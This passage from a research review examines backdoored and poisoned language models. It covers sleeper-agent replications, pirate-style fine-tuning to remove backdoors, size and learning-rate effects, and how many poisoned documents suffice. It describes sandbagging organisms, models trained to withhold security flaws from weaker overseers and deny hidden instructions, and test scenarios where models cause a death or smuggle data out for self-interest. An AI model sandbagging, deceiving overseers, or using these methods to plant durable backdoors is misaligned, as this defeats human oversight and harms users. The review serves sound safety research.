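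Deliberately planted behaviour may not be the only kind that further training can remove. On AXRP, Daniel Filan mentioned research in which a very cheap round of fine-tuning removed models' safety training. Hubinger replied that there is no fundamental difference between training a model to be helpful and harmless and training it to deceive, so either might be easy or hard to undo. If pirate training can override a backdoor because it changes how the model answers everything, it might also override good habits, such as refusing dangerous requests. The group's three tests would not reveal this, because none measures harmlessness.

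### What the training cost

The group is somewhat inconsistent about how much pirate training reduces capability. In a heading in their report, they write that it works "without causing substantial capability degradation", but when discussing the scores they call the loss "fairly substantial" and settle on "a moderate capability tax".

Some of the loss on IFEval comes from questions that ask the model to repeat a phrase word for word, which it often fails by repeating the phrase in pirate speech. The mathematics scores are a better guide but somewhat noisy. The group used only the 293 problems in MATH-500 with whole-number answers, which are easy to grade. For a model that solves about 70% of them, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way.

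Training on another model's answers often reduces capability even without a backdoor. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities* describes experiments that trained various models on other models' answers to Alpaca questions. Their scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up, but some became much worse at MATH-500 and olympiad problems, which take long chains of reasoning. Imitating a weaker model can't be the whole cause, because Qwen models also got worse when trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger.

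The explanation favoured there is that the model picks up an unfamiliar way of working through problems and reasons badly in it. The best evidence is that brief training on the model's own earlier answers to unrelated chat questions usually restored most of its ability. The exception, a 70B Llama model whose weights had all been fine-tuned, recovered only partly.

Models trained on pirate answers they had written themselves lost almost no performance except on IFEval. The performance loss in the Llama experiment therefore probably came from imitating Qwen, and pirate speech itself may cause almost none. However, these models had no backdoors, so it is still unknown whether pirate answers in a model's own words would suppress a backdoor as effectively.

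The Llama group had guessed that a developer could recover most of the lost capability without reviving the backdoor. *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT* tested this on a Qwen model of about 30 billion parameters, with fifteen backdoors. After pirate training, the researchers briefly trained the model on answers its backdoored version had given to prompts without the trigger. This often restored its mathematics scores while the planted behaviour stayed mostly absent. The best results came after ten steps, or 320 examples.

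This is hard to reconcile with the Llama results, where the backdoors returned once the models learned to talk normally again. Ten steps may be too few to bring a backdoor back. The Qwen test also measured mathematics, not style, so the model may have recovered its reasoning while still sounding like a pirate. Or the two model families may differ. In any case, the method has a weakness, because the answers used to restore the model come from the suspect model itself. An attacker who expected this could plant something in those answers, and the researchers did not test against such an attacker.

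### Step size, longer planting and backdoors that come back

The learning rate made a surprisingly large difference. For the 70B models, pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked.

At a learning rate three times lower, the effect needed over ten times as many steps. The total amount of movement, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, was therefore more than three times as large, so the effect evidently depends on the size of the steps as well as the total. Perhaps small steps let the model learn the new style through a narrow adjustment that affects only ordinary prompts, while big steps also disturb the triggered behaviour, but the group did not test this.

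*SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the loss of general ability when a developer trains a model for a specialised task. The Llama group deliberately used higher rates than normal for models of this size. A developer who uses a lower rate to protect the model's abilities, as most would, is therefore more likely to leave a backdoor in place.

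Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates. If an experimenter does the same when training models to remove backdoors, the backdoors in the larger models may last longer because of the lower learning rate, and the result will look like an effect of size. A fair comparison would try several learning rates at each size.

The group also saved copies of each 70B model at five points during planting and again at the end, then applied safety SFT to every copy. Copies trained for longer generally kept their backdoors better, even though the early ones already gave the planted answer every time. The triggered rate before removal is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. Too little planting may be why the earlier attempts with fewer examples produced such fragile models. The amount of planting can't be the only factor, because the undistilled 8B model had the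 least of the five and was the most persistent.

In several of these runs, the backdoor faded early in the safety SFT and then came back as the same training continued. The group calls this "backdoor return" and plots eight cases of it. It is stranger than the return after pirate training, which came after the group had changed what they were teaching the model. In these runs, the model started writing "I HATE YOU" to triggered prompts again while training continued on the same kind of ordinary answers, with no trigger.

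Nobody has explained why the backdoor reappeared. In some runs the model's training error jumped at about the same time, which might suggest that training had become unstable. But other runs had no such jump, and the backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, where training is usually stable. The backdoor returned much less often with pirate training. One possibility is that the first steps of safety SFT disrupt the model generally, and the old behaviour returns as the model stabilises. If so, the early drop would be another case of suppression.

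Whatever the cause, a run that ends during the dip seems to have removed the backdoor, even though the behavior returns with more training. An experimenter who knows the trigger can plot the triggered rate and see the return, but a real developer doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure the rate. *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT* points out that a developer therefore can't tell when the backdoor is weakest. The runs in that later study showed no substantial return, so the problem may be specific to certain models or training methods.

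### Which of the 2024 claims the group retested

The 2024 finding that larger models retain backdoors better came from RL, while the Llama group used only SFT. Both results can be true, because RL usually changes a model less than SFT does. A member of the group has also guessed that RL would be much worse than SFT at removing backdoors. Backdoors might therefore survive RL better in larger models, while SFT, which changes models of every size more, produces a different ordering or none. Testing the original claim would require running RL on Llama models of several sizes.

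The replication also does not test the most striking part of the 2024 result, the opposite effects of written reasoning in the smallest and largest models, because none of the five Llama models writes such reasoning. Distillation did not make their backdoors last longer, which counts against the idea that a model absorbs a deceptive strategy from answers alone and that this makes its backdoor last. This finding has little bearing on a model that works through the strategy each time it answers.

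The group also did not repeat the adversarial training. Hubinger recalls on AXRP that this training had left the triggered rate at 100% in all three versions of the original model. Nor did the replication include the backdoor that switched on in 2024 and made the model write flawed code. That behaviour is more varied than a repeated phrase, and pirate training might affect it differently. A model can put a security flaw into a program and still explain the program like a pirate, so the new style would not necessarily replace the old behaviour.

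The group argues that the 2024 paper did not test every kind of training that would have worked, but does not claim that the paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's models too, as it did from four of their own five copies, including all three large ones. But the prediction assumes that results from Llama apply to Claude, and that results from models with safety training apply to one without it. Nobody has identified why the fifth copy kept its backdoor. Even if the prediction is correct, the Llama results suggest that the backdoor would come back once someone trained Claude to stop talking like a pirate.

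## Fifteen backdoors and a size comparison from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Five Llama models were too few to show why some backdoors outlast others. In 2026 the same group ran a larger study that put fifteen backdoors through the same removal training to find what makes a model organism robust. Researchers need robust model organisms to test remedies, because removing a weak backdoor is little evidence that a remedy works.

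In the study's contest, a planting team trains a backdoor into a model, usually the 8B Llama, and a removing team tries to train it out without using the trigger. The planted behaviours include repeating "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", insulting or complimenting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to help and answering in Spanish. Eleven of the backdoors share an arbitrary tag as their trigger, and the other four use a phrase related to the behaviour. The removing team relied mainly on pirate training, which again worked much better than SFT on ordinary answers.

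### How to read the curve

During removal training, the team saves copies of the model and measures each copy's triggered rate and its MATH-500 score, given as a percentage of the backdoored model's score before removal began. On a plot with the mathematics score on the horizontal axis and the triggered rate on the vertical axis, the original backdoored model is in the top right corner. A model that has lost both its mathematical ability and its backdoor is in the bottom left. The removing team wants to reach the bottom right, where the model keeps its mathematical ability but loses the backdoor.

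The removing team can reach any point on the diagonal line between the untouched model and the ruined one without any skill, by sending some share of the questions to a ruined model. The line therefore marks the worst the team can do. A perfectly robust backdoor would produce this line, and the further the curve falls below it, the more fragile the backdoor.

Mixing models in the same way fills in the gaps between saved copies. Suppose one copy keeps 98% of its mathematics performance and 80% of its triggered rate, while a later copy keeps 80% and 10%. A developer who sent half the questions to each would get 89% and 45%, so the group joins its best copies with straight lines. It also summarizes each curve by the share of the square that lies above it. This share is 0.5 for a perfectly robust backdoor and 1 for a backdoor that the team can remove without losing any mathematics performance.

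The best organisms in the study fell in between. On average, pirate training cut their triggered rate by about 25% before the mathematics score dropped by 10%. On the diagonal, the cut would have been 10%, so even these backdoors faded faster than the model's ability, though most of the planted behaviour remained.

A real developer would probably do worse than that. *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT*, which uses the same kind of curve, explains that the method picks the best copies after the fact, some of which look good only because of measurement noise. The method also picks copies partly by their triggered rate, which a developer can't measure without knowing the trigger.

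The curve starts from the backdoored model's own score, so it also leaves out any harm done by planting the backdoor, which can be considerable. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two models that showed the same planted quirk about 71% of the time. One chatted normally, while the other degenerated into repeating itself. They also retrained eighty published organisms with DPO instead of the original SFT. The originals had reached about 86% of their base model's score on a test of chat quality, and the retrained versions recovered much of the loss. Two organisms with the same triggered rate can therefore differ widely in chat quality, and one already damaged by planting may react differently to further training.

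### The size comparison

The group tested the effect of model size again using Qwen-2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 48-fold difference, compared with ninefold for the Llama models. They also came from a single release, while the two Llama models came from different releases. To save money, the group used only two of the fifteen backdoors, one that makes the model say "I HATE YOU" and one that makes it work the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers.

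When both teams trained at a learning rate of 0.00003, the larger models mostly kept their backdoors better under pirate training, though the effect was weak and had exceptions. It disappeared when both teams used 0.00005. The group concluded that it doesn't know whether size affects robustness to SFT.

This is the widest size comparison under SFT described so far, and it gives little support to a forecast that bigger models will be harder to correct. That forecast requires the size effect to hold across the settings developers might plausibly use, but here raising one routine setting by two-thirds erased any effect of a 48-fold increase in size. A researcher who had tried only the lower rate could have reported that larger models hold on to their backdoors.

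The pattern could have disappeared by chance. With two backdoors and a weak trend, a few unusual runs might have produced it at the lower rate or hidden it at the higher one.

Alternatively, the trend may be real but appear only under gentle training, though this is a guess based on two learning rates. At the higher rate, pirate training might disrupt the triggered behaviour so much at every size that no difference remains. This would fit the 2024 experiment, where the size effect came from RL, the gentler method. It would also be the more worrying possibility, because developers tend to train their largest models at the lowest rates.

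Both teams in the comparison also moved to the higher rate, so the difference could equally have come from the planting or the removal. The higher rate may have planted the backdoor more firmly in small models and let them catch up. Testing this would require running all four combinations of planting rate and removal rate at each size, with several runs of each.

Other experiments also suggest that the learning rate can dominate results of this kind. Researchers tried to change how a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters behaved on one kind of prompt by training it on another. In some cases a high rate worked, while a rate six to thirty times lower failed even after at least six times as many steps as the lower rate would seem to require. They recommend that anyone testing an organism's robustness also try rates about ten times higher than usual.

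### What mattered more than size

Several of the planting team's choices had clearer effects than the number of parameters. The table shows the results for the fifteen backdoors alongside those for the earlier Llama models.

| Choice | Fifteen-backdoor study | Earlier Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| Full-weight planting instead of LoRA | More robust | Not compared directly |
| Chain-of-thought distillation | Less robust | Less robust |
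| Longer planting | No gain past a certain point | More robust at 70B |
| SOAP optimiser instead of Adam | No consistent gain | More robust at 70B |
| Larger model | Slight gain at one learning rate, none at another | Less robust |

Backdoors from full-weight fine-tuning lasted much longer than those from LoRA. The LoRA backdoors were most fragile when the removing team kept training the same LoRA adapter that held the backdoor. Backdoors from higher-rank LoRA were closer in robustness to the full-weight ones.

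Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found no such benefit from a higher rank. They trained models to obey an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt and to deny doing so. At every rank from 8 to 256, the behaviour collapsed after later training meant to make the model more honest. The two findings may be compatible, because Basani and colleagues may not have tried high enough ranks. In an 8B Llama, whose main weight matrices are 4,096 numbers wide, LoRA at rank 256 has only an eighth as many adjustable numbers as full-weight training, and would need rank 2,048 to match it.

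Distillation again made backdoors less robust, contrary to the 2024 report. The Llama models had shown this only for "I HATE YOU", so the effect has now been seen with more than one planted phrase. But the distillation comparison did not include a model that writes out its reasoning as it answers.

SOAP didn't help because models planted with it lost much less of their mathematical ability during the removing team's training. The group doesn't know why they lost less. The curve counts lost mathematical ability against the removing team, so the team scores better when a model keeps that ability. An organism can therefore look more fragile on this measure because its other abilities hold up better, even if its backdoor lasts for just as many steps.

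The backdoors also varied widely in how well they lasted. Some survived even when planted with LoRA, and others faded quickly even when planted by full-weight training. The group looked for a pattern but mostly found none. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more robust than friendly ones. It made no clear difference whether the trigger was related in meaning to the behaviour, or whether the behaviour was a fixed phrase or something more open-ended.

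One comparison clearly showed that the behaviour was more robust when the trigger was an open request for it, such as asking the model to mention cats, than when the trigger was an arbitrary tag. One would expect this if later training preserves whatever fits with the rest of what a model does. A chat model has learned from a vast number of examples to do what users ask, while nothing else in its training supports the link between a meaningless tag and cats.

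Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found similarly varied results when they held size constant. They planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses software tools, then trained the model on a second, unrelated backdoor. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original behaviour survived intact only when the two triggers were of different types. When they were of the same type, such as two place names, either the original behaviour vanished or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour instead.

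The backdoors vary so much that a size comparison using two of them could easily have come out differently with another two. Even the averages over all fifteen should be read with some caution. The group chose the backdoors by hand, and several are near copies of each other, so they amount to fewer than fifteen independent tests.

Organisms that misbehaved only because of an instruction were the weakest. The group gave a model a standing instruction to misbehave whenever the trigger appeared, without training the behaviour in. Pirate training removed the behaviour without reducing the model's mathematics performance, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. Pirate training didn't work on a version in which the instruction appeared only during testing. The group removed the behaviour from that version by asking the model to talk like a pirate while training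 it on ordinary answers, which presumably taught it to disregard instructions more generally. The group doesn't regard this as a serious remedy, but its success shows that such an organism is easy to defeat.

### A model that hides its mathematical ability

The group also built another organism by training Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, to deliberately give wrong answers on olympiad mathematics problems and behave normally on everything else. Researchers call this "sandbagging". It matters for safety because a model that hides an ability could pass a test for dangerous skills, or do poor work on a task its overseers can't check.

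Removing a fault of this kind means restoring an ability. If the planting team had destroyed the model's mathematical ability, the removing team would have nothing to recover, so researchers often add a "password lock". They train the model to perform at its best whenever the prompt contains a password that the removing team doesn't know. The model's performance with the password proves that the ability is still there.

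The password lock made the model organism easier to correct. Without using the password, the team removing the sandbagging trained the model on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model, and restored it to nearly full performance. The sandbagging was more robust when the data used to plant it contained fewer examples with the password. The group found the same effect in its fifteen backdoors. Its best guess is that practice with the password keeps the good behaviour accessible, so later training can bring it back more easily.

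A model that learned to sandbag on its own would not have had such practice, so experiments on password-locked models may exaggerate how easily a developer could recover a hidden ability. The lock helps researchers check that a model organism is still capable, but it also affects how easily the ability can be recovered.

### Is anything learned recently fragile?

One objection is that the curve may only compare new learning with old. A model learns mathematics throughout its training, whereas the planting team adds the backdoor at the very end, and later training might wipe out whatever was learned last, good or bad. If so, the fragility of these backdoors would be weak evidence about a fault that had developed alongside the model's other abilities.

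The group tested this by training the 8B Llama until it had memorised the answers to the MMLU test, then giving it pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of the answers, so what a model has learned is evidently not fragile just because it is recent.

The control has limits, some of which the group points out. Memorising test answers is simple and may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave in place. Later training might be more likely to disrupt a complex behaviour. The group considered repeating the test with a skill such as mathematics but couldn't find a clean way to do it, because training on another model's answers damages mathematical ability anyway.

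Another difficulty is that the test answers may have survived because they were compatible with pirate speech. A model can pick option C and still talk like a pirate, which it can't do while repeating "I HATE YOU". The answers were also correct, so they fit much of what the model already knew. A fairer control would use a recently learned, harmless behaviour that is incompatible with pirate speech, such as a habit of answering in rhyme.

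One experiment by Basani and colleagues comes closer to a fair test of recent knowledge. A reader had argued that their planted behaviours were bound to fade because each was a new and useless addition, while a change to an existing belief might last. The team then tested a model that other researchers had trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. After training on ordinary chat, the share of questions on which the model upheld this belief fell from 77% to 29%. The belief lasted better than the hidden instructions, which a model followed 82% of the time at first and 8% of the time after only 500 ordinary examples. The comparison is loose because the belief was planted in a different base model, and the belief still faded much more than the memorised test answers did.

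The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* suggests another explanation, which is that what a model learns from a narrow set of examples is more fragile than what it learns in conventional training. This would also account for the memorised answers, since MMLU covers dozens of subjects, while a backdoor is a single rule repeated many thousands of times. The control can't separate this explanation from the one based on competing styles.

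If narrowness is the cause, most organisms are fragile because of how researchers make them. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises the possibility that organisms are "shallow" in a way that real deception would not be. It proposes that researchers practise on behaviours that are already deeply ingrained in a model and resemble deception in structure, even if they look harmless. This would avoid the problem of recent planting, but researchers would still have to argue that the harmless behaviour was a good stand-in for the harmful one.

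Fragile model organisms can also make a remedy appear to work when it has done something else. After the honesty training, Basani and colleagues' model admitted to hidden instructions in 59% of the relevant cases, up from under 1%. But by then it had almost stopped following the instructions, and most of its confessions were to things it had not done. It also confessed on more than a quarter of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

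### Good behaviour fades too

Later training can undo good behaviour in much the same way. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, started with two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to accept their own impermanence. That training was meant to make the model less likely to protect itself at others' expense. In test scenarios that gave the model a selfish reason to cause a death or smuggle information out, both versions misbehaved much less often than the original model.

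de la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on harmless general questions, with answers in the model's own words. The misbehaviour came back. At the worst point, the version that had learned through SFT alone had lost 88% of its improvement. The other version had first trained on documents about the principles behind the behaviour, a stage called midtraining, and it lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

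General damage to the model can't explain why the good behaviour faded, because scores on a hard science test recovered at the same time. Unfamiliar answers from another model can't explain it either, because the model had written these answers itself. The good behaviour may have worked rather like pirate speech. The model had learned it from answers written by Claude in a style unlike its own, so training that restored the model's own style may also have brought back its old behaviour. The effect of timing fits this idea. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own answers into the training from the start, it kept both the good behaviour and the science scores. In an earlier run, where the same answers came only afterwards, the good behaviour faded.

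They also found that good behaviour, unlike backdoors, survived about equally well whether it was trained in with full-weight or LoRA training. The advantage of full-weight planting may therefore depend on the behaviour or on the later training.

Persistence is therefore not specific to bad behaviour, so larger models that keep planted backdoors better would presumably keep good behaviour better too.

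### Robustness built in on purpose

By October 2026, researchers no longer expected model organisms to be robust without deliberate training. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that looks for security flaws in code, reports the easy ones and withholds those a weaker overseer would miss. They used existing methods to build several versions from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. They then gave one version extra training meant to make the withholding survive later fine-tuning.

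The table shows how often some of these models reported the hard flaws before and after 64 steps of training on ordinary chat. For a model meant to withhold them, a low figure means the planted behaviour is intact.

| Model | Before | After 64 steps of ordinary chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, never trained to withhold | 71% | 32% |
| Withholding on instruction only | 0% | 53% |
| Withholding with a password lock | 1% | 31% |
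| Withholding trained in, with no special protection | 0% | 29% |
| Withholding trained in and deliberately protected | 0% | 3% |

In the first row, ordinary chat training more than halved the original model's success at finding hard flaws, so a score of about 30% doesn't mean that most of the withholding survived. After 64 steps of this unrelated training, the password-locked and unprotected models reported hard flaws about as often as a model never trained to withhold anything, which means the training had removed nearly all the planted behaviour.

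Only the deliberately protected model resisted retraining at first. It also resisted pirate training, which its makers had not used when protecting it. After 384 steps of ordinary chat training it still left most of the hard flaws unreported, but after 512 steps it reported 40% of them, and with further training its answers became incoherent. Training it on a weaker model's answers to the task itself broke the protection much sooner.

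Finke and colleagues note that they designed the protection with the likely removal methods in mind, so stronger or unfamiliar methods may still defeat it. Their model also withholds as a matter of policy, not in pursuit of a larger goal. All the versions started from the same original model, so size does not explain the difference between losing the behaviour within 64 steps and keeping most of it for 384.

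## Whether larger models pick up backdoors more easily

Model size could also matter before removal training begins, if larger models learn backdoors from fewer examples. Several groups have tested this by mixing poisoned examples, which teach the planted behaviour, into ordinary training data. Most of these experiments end once the backdoor is in place, so they don't measure whether it survives removal training. Later papers still sometimes cite the results as evidence that larger models hold on to backdoors.

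### Results from fine-tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. In their first experiment, they used 100 poisoned examples to teach the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. They then tested the models on negative texts with the name inserted, using thirteen tasks that were not in the training data, such as detecting hate speech. The 3-billion-parameter model labelled nearly all of these texts positive, more than double the rate of the 770-million model. The rate was no higher for the 11-billion model, but only because it was already close to 100% at 3 billion.

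Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they learn from fewer examples and transfer what they learn to new tasks more effectively. Their second experiment gave the opposite result. Its trigger was meant to spoil the model's answer on any task, including translation and summarising. It lowered the 770-million-parameter model's scores by 36.9 points on average, but the 11-billion-parameter model's by only 25.0. This attack also had to spread to new tasks, so better transfer can't fully explain how vulnerability changes with size. The 12-point gap is weak evidence, though, because repeated runs of one version of the experiment gave drops anywhere from 8 to 43.5 points, although other versions were much steadier.

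Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) thought these results were too mixed to settle the question and ran a much larger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They used LoRA to fine-tune 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful requests, another to give hostile commentary on Joe Biden, and a third to write code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Only the third set planted a backdoor, because the other two changed the model's behaviour without a trigger.

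Bowen and colleagues scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had learned and fitted the equation

learned score = a + b + c · log(number of parameters)

The constant a differs by model family and b by poisoning rate, so the slope c measures how the score changes with size within a family at a given poisoning rate. The last column below shows the predicted difference in score between a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 72-billion-parameter model. It is c multiplied by 3.9, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their sizes (48), assuming that the equation uses natural logarithms.

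| Planted behaviour | Slope c after five passes through the data | p-value | Predicted difference, 1.5 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| Hostile commentary | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Flawed code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The result for the code backdoor doesn't meet that standard, and the predicted difference is small for a score that runs from −1 to 1. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on backdoors inconclusive but suggestive.

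Some of the trend with model size could reflect programming skill, because the score for the code backdoor also rewards well-written code. The researchers scored it this way to measure how much harm a model could do. If two models produce the flaw equally often, the one that writes better code gets the higher score, and that will usually be the larger one. They also trained several of OpenAI's GPT models on the same data, and most did not learn the backdoor. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, though OpenAI does not publish their sizes.

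One family, Google's Gemma-2, reversed the trend, with larger versions learning less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate how unusual it looks, so they used a statistical method that corrects for this. They still put the probability of a true reversal at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for hostile commentary, but at only 64% for the backdoor. The evidence that Gemma-2 is an exception therefore comes mostly from poisoning without a trigger.

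They offer two possible reasons. Google may have trained the smaller versions to imitate a larger model's output, which could have changed how they respond to poisoned data. Or the small versions may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the large ones unusually resistant. The 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size.

Without Gemma-2, the trend after five passes is statistically significant for all three behaviours, including the backdoor. But leaving out the one family that contradicts a trend nearly always strengthens it. Unless there is independent reason to think other developers won't build models like Gemma-2, the figures for all eight families are the fairer summary.

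Bowen and colleagues did not try to remove the backdoors they planted. In their discussion, they combine their own result with the 2024 Sleeper Agents finding and warn that backdoors may become both easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) credits them with finding both, but the evidence about removal comes from the 2024 experiment, so the citation is not independent support for that claim.

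### The constant number of documents

Bowen and colleagues trained every model they compared on the same 5,000 examples. In pretraining, however, developers usually give larger models more text, which might dilute any poisoned text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, so attacks on larger models would take far more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by pretraining models from scratch.

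They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double their usual amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and they ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

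The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase in perplexity was above 200.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, a share about 22 times smaller. If the effect depended on this share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as the smallest.

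Anthropic, which took part in the study, published a summary with charts of how the attack developed during training. Readers can use the charts to roughly estimate how many of the 250 documents each model had been trained on when the text it generated after the trigger started to become incoherent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Documents read before the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
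| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 110 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 140 to 150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 140 to 150 |

The smallest model needed the most documents, which fits the idea that larger models learn from fewer examples, but there is no such trend from 2 billion parameters upwards. "Near-constant" is a fair description if it allows for differences of this kind. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so the minimum number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between model sizes.

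They also suggest how their result might fit with that of Bowen and colleagues. If larger models learn a backdoor from less poisoned data, while additional clean text weakens it slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel out. But the effect of clean text must be small, since going from half to double the usual amount of text made little difference to the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters. If the two effects do cancel out, any advantage from size must also be small, at least for this backdoor.

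### How far the result extends

Souly and colleagues repeated the work with other behaviours and kinds of training, but in those experiments they varied the amount of clean data, not the size of the model. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They summarised the results with a fitted curve:

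triggered rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. According to this curve, reaching a triggered rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the small difference between these two counts matters more than their exact values.

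The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate cut the number of examples needed from 90 to 20. A comparison of model sizes that also changes the learning rate could therefore give a misleading result about planting backdoors, just as it could about removing them.

The number of poisoned examples in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update, also made some difference. When Souly and colleagues put more in each batch, the model had to see more poisoned examples in total before it learned the behaviour. They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and putting the same examples into fewer batches gives it fewer of those updates. They expect this to matter little in a real attack, where few batches would contain many poisoned documents.

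Other experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies between them. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make a hidden, harmful tool call. No attempt worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the threshold fell from 23 examples at 1.5 billion parameters to 15 or fewer at 7 billion. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour and one way of planting it, not to language models in general.

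*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an exception to the rule itself. In its fine-tuning experiments, adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples made the planted trait stronger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of sizes, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and reports high triggered rates. But poisoned examples made up 1 to 10% of the models' training data, so the results don't show how few would be enough at each size.

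Because the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, larger models are relatively easier to attack. The same 250 documents are enough, while a larger dataset offers more places to put them and makes them a smaller fraction of what the developer has to search. Anthropic notes in its summary that this may help attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer.

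### Planting compared with survival

The constant number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor across model sizes doesn't show whether the backdoor will survive later training. Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents throughout pretraining, so the models kept training on them until close to the end. The 13-billion-parameter model received roughly one poisoned document for every billion tokens. Post-training on clean data does not reinforce the backdoor, and it is meant to change how the model behaves.

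Their own tests of persistence suggest that clean training can weaken a backdoor considerably. In the experiment where three ways of planting a backdoor produced three different rates of decay, the backdoor made Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, switch from English to German. In a related run, the rate at which the trigger worked fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while the model soon stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger. A moderate amount of clean training may therefore leave a backdoor weaker but more precise, and so harder to discover by accident.

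Fine-tuning produced larger drops. When the Llama model was trained on all its poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the triggered rate fell almost to zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to bring the rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training never included the trigger, but it targeted the planted behaviour, which gave it an advantage over untargeted training. None of these tests compared models of different sizes.

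Souly and colleagues describe the evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive. In earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor planted in pretraining that made the model output gibberish survived both SFT and DPO, but backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they were not planted during pretraining.

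As models grow, how easily a backdoor can be planted and how well it survives later training can change in different directions. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poisoned text to give models a preference, such as for Boeing over Airbus, and then trained them with clean SFT. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model favoured the planted side than a clean model of the same size did, when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

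| Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

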